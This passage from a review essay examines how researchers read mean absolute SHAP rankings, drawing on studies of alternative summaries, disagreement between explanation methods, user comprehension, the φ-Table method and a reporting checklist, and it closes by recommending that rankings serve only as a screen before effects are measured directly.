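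*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) is more careful, describing its SHAP rankings as specific to the model and useful for generating hypotheses. It warns that, with a small group of patients from one hospital, the rankings may vary from sample to sample. Five clinicians rated the explanations and agreed that the high ranks of weight regain, body mass index and a blood sugar measure matched their experience. Their agreement makes the ranking plausible, but even when a model relies on a sensible feature, changing that feature can change the output only slightly.

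These cases don't show how common each kind of reading is. In *CLE-SH*, Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) reviewed recent papers that used SHAP and found that researchers often chose the number of "important" features subjectively and judged the plots by eye, without statistical tests. Their software sets the number of features and tests for patterns in the SHAP values. This can keep researchers from reading meaning into random differences, but a statistically significant difference between two features' SHAP values doesn't establish which feature has the larger effect.

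### Four summaries of the same scores

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten experienced developers. All ten used rankings by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work, including some who pointed out that this average underrates features that are rare but influential.

Okeson and colleagues compared the average with three other summaries of the same SHAP values:

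- the range, from a feature's lowest SHAP value to its highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of inputs for which the feature is among the three with the largest absolute SHAP values.

They tried these on two models. One used the Adult data set, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The other used NHANES, a US health survey, to predict the risk of death. Age ranked first by mean absolute SHAP in both models, but the ranks of other features changed considerably.

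In the income model, capital loss ranked 8th by average and 2nd by range because a few people had extremely large losses. Capital gain ranked 3rd by average but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a much lower average (0.43 against 0.73) but was in the top three for 34%. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked highly by typical range. Large SHAP values for the red cell count may therefore have come from a few unusual patients.

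Okeson and colleagues warn that an average can hide harmful behaviour towards a small group, such as patients with a particular illness. Their two case studies show how the average can conceal a feature that matters mainly for a minority, though they don't demonstrate such harm. The typical range can also conceal such a feature. If a feature changes the prediction for only 3% of people, and by the same amount each time, its typical range is zero. Averaging the scores separately for each group of interest would be a more direct check.

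They then showed seven of the developers first the usual ranking and then all four. Five looked for features whose rank changed between charts and tried to find out why. One noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is probably a data error. The developers became less certain about what the model had learned. Several worried about how long comparing charts would take.

Three of the seven looked for features that ranked highly in several charts, which made them more confident that those features were influential. However, all four charts summarise the same SHAP values, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about effects. In the earlier model $x_1x_2+0.6x_3$, the average, the range and the typical range all rank $x_3$ first, although flipping $x_1$ or $x_2$ changes the output more than flipping $x_3$ does.

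### Choosing between explanations that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what data scientists do when two methods explain the same prediction differently. Their results concern single inputs rather than averages over many. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 said they almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features came top (21), the signs of their scores (19) and their order (18). All but one said that the numbers themselves can't be compared across methods, since a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value measure different things.

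How much two methods disagree depends heavily on the data. On photographs divided into regions, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90. For individual pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues then showed five pairs of bar charts to 25 people, about half of whom had taken part in the interviews. Both charts in a pair explained the same prediction by a neural network that used seven features to classify criminal defendants as likely or unlikely to reoffend. The team chose pairs that disagreed strongly and asked participants which explanation they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0%.

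Participants' most common reasons for favoring a method were that it had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons depends on how the network responds when a feature changes. The network had seven features, so someone with access to it could have replaced them one at a time with a typical value and compared the seven results.

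Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve them. Only two mentioned a measure of how well an explanation matches the model. The sample is small, but it suggests that SHAP's popularity is weak evidence that its rankings are accurate.

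### How readers interpret the charts

Several newer studies examine whether people understand and like SHAP charts. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), heart specialists and other health professionals valued SHAP charts as a quick overview, although some were initially confused by the axis and its units. Experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the EU's data protection law, were less positive, and two thought the charts might mislead people. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) had 20 people generate and interpret SHAP explanations, but the aim was to measure usability and satisfaction. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared comprehension and trust across six kinds of chart, including two SHAP charts and one that plotted how the output changes as one feature changes.

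*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) comes closest to testing how readers understand the size of a score. It showed people an explanation of a predicted health risk and asked what a feature's percentage meant. One of the four options was the change in predicted risk if the feature's value moved to the baseline. That answer was correct for some of the explanations and wrong for others. The question tested only the definition of a score for a single patient.

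None of these studies tests whether readers of a mean absolute SHAP chart infer that a longer bar means a larger effect. A study could ask readers to predict how far the output will move after a stated change to each feature, then run the model and compare the results with their predictions.

There is some indirect evidence that people make this inference. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how ordinary users understand explanations, some participants assumed that importance scores were causal, and participants were inclined to act first on the features with the highest scores.

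People also generalise too readily from single explanations. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) studied a classifier of film reviews. In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48 and "for" had a value close to zero. But words more positive than "memorable" had SHAP values of at least 0.48 only 3.1% of the time, and more than a third of common function words had scores further than 0.05 from zero. A reader would therefore be wrong to conclude from that one review that very positive words always score highly or that words like "for" never matter. Such checks can correct false beliefs about the scores, but they don't test whether the scores match effects on the model's output.

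### Adding direction and fidelity to the ranking

*φ-Table* proposes replacing the SHAP bar chart with a table. It uses SHAP only to select features, then fits a linear model to the original model's outputs, with every selected feature rescaled to the same spread. For each feature, the table reports the SHAP average, the linear coefficient, a confidence interval and a measure of how much the coefficient changes when the inputs are resampled. It also reports fidelity, the share of the variation in the original model's outputs that the linear model reproduces.

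In a model of Californian house prices, average household occupancy ranks 2nd by SHAP, but its coefficient is −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.07. Latitude ranks 3rd and has a coefficient of −0.61. Readers could not tell from the SHAP bar chart alone that occupancy has no clear overall direction. Occupancy may still have large effects, because a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others can have a coefficient near zero.

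Applying the method to four of the earlier small models shows which errors it can reveal. In the last row, SHAP uses a baseline of zero and each feature is on in 90% of inputs.

| Model and intervention | Larger SHAP average | Larger coefficient | Fidelity | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two courses, one extra mark | B | B | 100% | A |
| Rare feature, flipped | C | R | 100% | R |
| Interaction, one feature flipped | x₃ | x₃ | 26% | x₁ and x₂ |
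| Interchangeable features, one removed | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ | 55% | x₃ |

Ranking by the coefficients corrects the order of the rare feature and the interchangeable ones. For the interaction, a reader can see from the low fidelity that a linear summary misses most of the model's behaviour, but can only find out that $x_1$ and $x_2$ rank too low by changing them. The table gives no sign of the problem with the two courses, because rescaling removes the difference between a mark in A and a mark in B. Dividing each coefficient by the spread of the course's marks would restore the effect of one extra mark.

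The table also can't include a feature that SHAP screened out, such as one that affects the output despite having a SHAP value of zero. Its confidence intervals don't account for this selection.

### Stating the assumptions

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things that a study using attributions should report. These include the exact output being explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the treatment of missing features, the amount of sampling and the known weaknesses of the method for the data at hand. Authors should also say whether they dropped the signs of the scores or averaged them. Sarpong and Commey do not present the checklist as an agreed standard, and they designed it mainly for explanations of single predictions.

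Applying the checklist to the nanoparticle study would expose several problems. Mehradfar and colleagues name the SHAP software for each model but not the baseline, so readers can't tell what values replaced each feature when the scores were calculated. A required statement about correlated features would probably have drawn attention to the two amide columns.

Sarpong and Commey also list misreadings they found in published work, including the belief that raising a feature by one unit changes the prediction by the size of its attribution. In the grades example, a student's score of 72 in course A has a SHAP value of 1.5, but one more mark raises the grade by 0.75. Reporting the baseline and the scale of each feature makes this mistake easier to notice.

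Most of the checklist covers how a study calculated its scores, but one item calls for a test of whether the scores match the model's behaviour. Researchers can meet this item with an intervention, such as deleting features or adding noise. The choice of test matters because scores that predict the effect of small changes to a feature may not predict the effect of removing it.

A prediction error is also hard to interpret without the size of the effects being predicted. In an example report for a model that predicts the probability of default on a loan, Sarpong and Commey give a mean squared error of 0.012 for predicting the effects of small random changes to the inputs. If the error is measured in probability, the typical error is about 11 percentage points. The effects could be smaller than that, in which case giving every feature a score of zero would have predicted them better.

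### SHAP as a cheap screen

The best defence of SHAP rankings is that they give researchers somewhere to start. Nobody can study 808 features closely, but a quick ranking can suggest 20 to examine first. The developers interviewed by Okeson and colleagues used rankings to choose features for closer analysis and to check that a model wasn't relying on something absurd. For screening, a ranking only needs to put the important features near the top, because someone can check them afterwards.

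The argument that changing features directly takes too much computation is strongest for models that are slow to run, such as large language models. It is much weaker for the tabular models in most of these applied studies. In the nanoparticle study, replacing each of the 808 features once in each of the roughly 95 test recipes would take about 77,000 predictions, which models made of a few hundred decision trees can make quickly. KernelSHAP also runs the model on many altered inputs, so a researcher with enough computing power to use it can usually change features one at a time as well.

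Direct measurement also lets researchers test changes that are possible in practice. A chemist can replace one ionizable lipid with another, but can't change just one of a lipid's 158 chemical descriptors and leave the rest alone. Researchers can estimate how the model responds to a different lipid by replacing all 158 values with those of another real lipid. When they change an ingredient's share, they should likewise adjust the other shares so that the total remains 100%.

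Researchers can reasonably use a SHAP ranking to choose candidate features if they measure those features' effects before comparing their importance, and limit their conclusions to the model until they have outside evidence. They should also look at the range or the largest scores, so that they don't miss features that matter for only a few people. Before discarding low-ranked features, they should change some of them, singly and in groups, to check that the output hardly moves. Averaging SHAP values over data with separately shuffled columns gives some additional protection when features are correlated.
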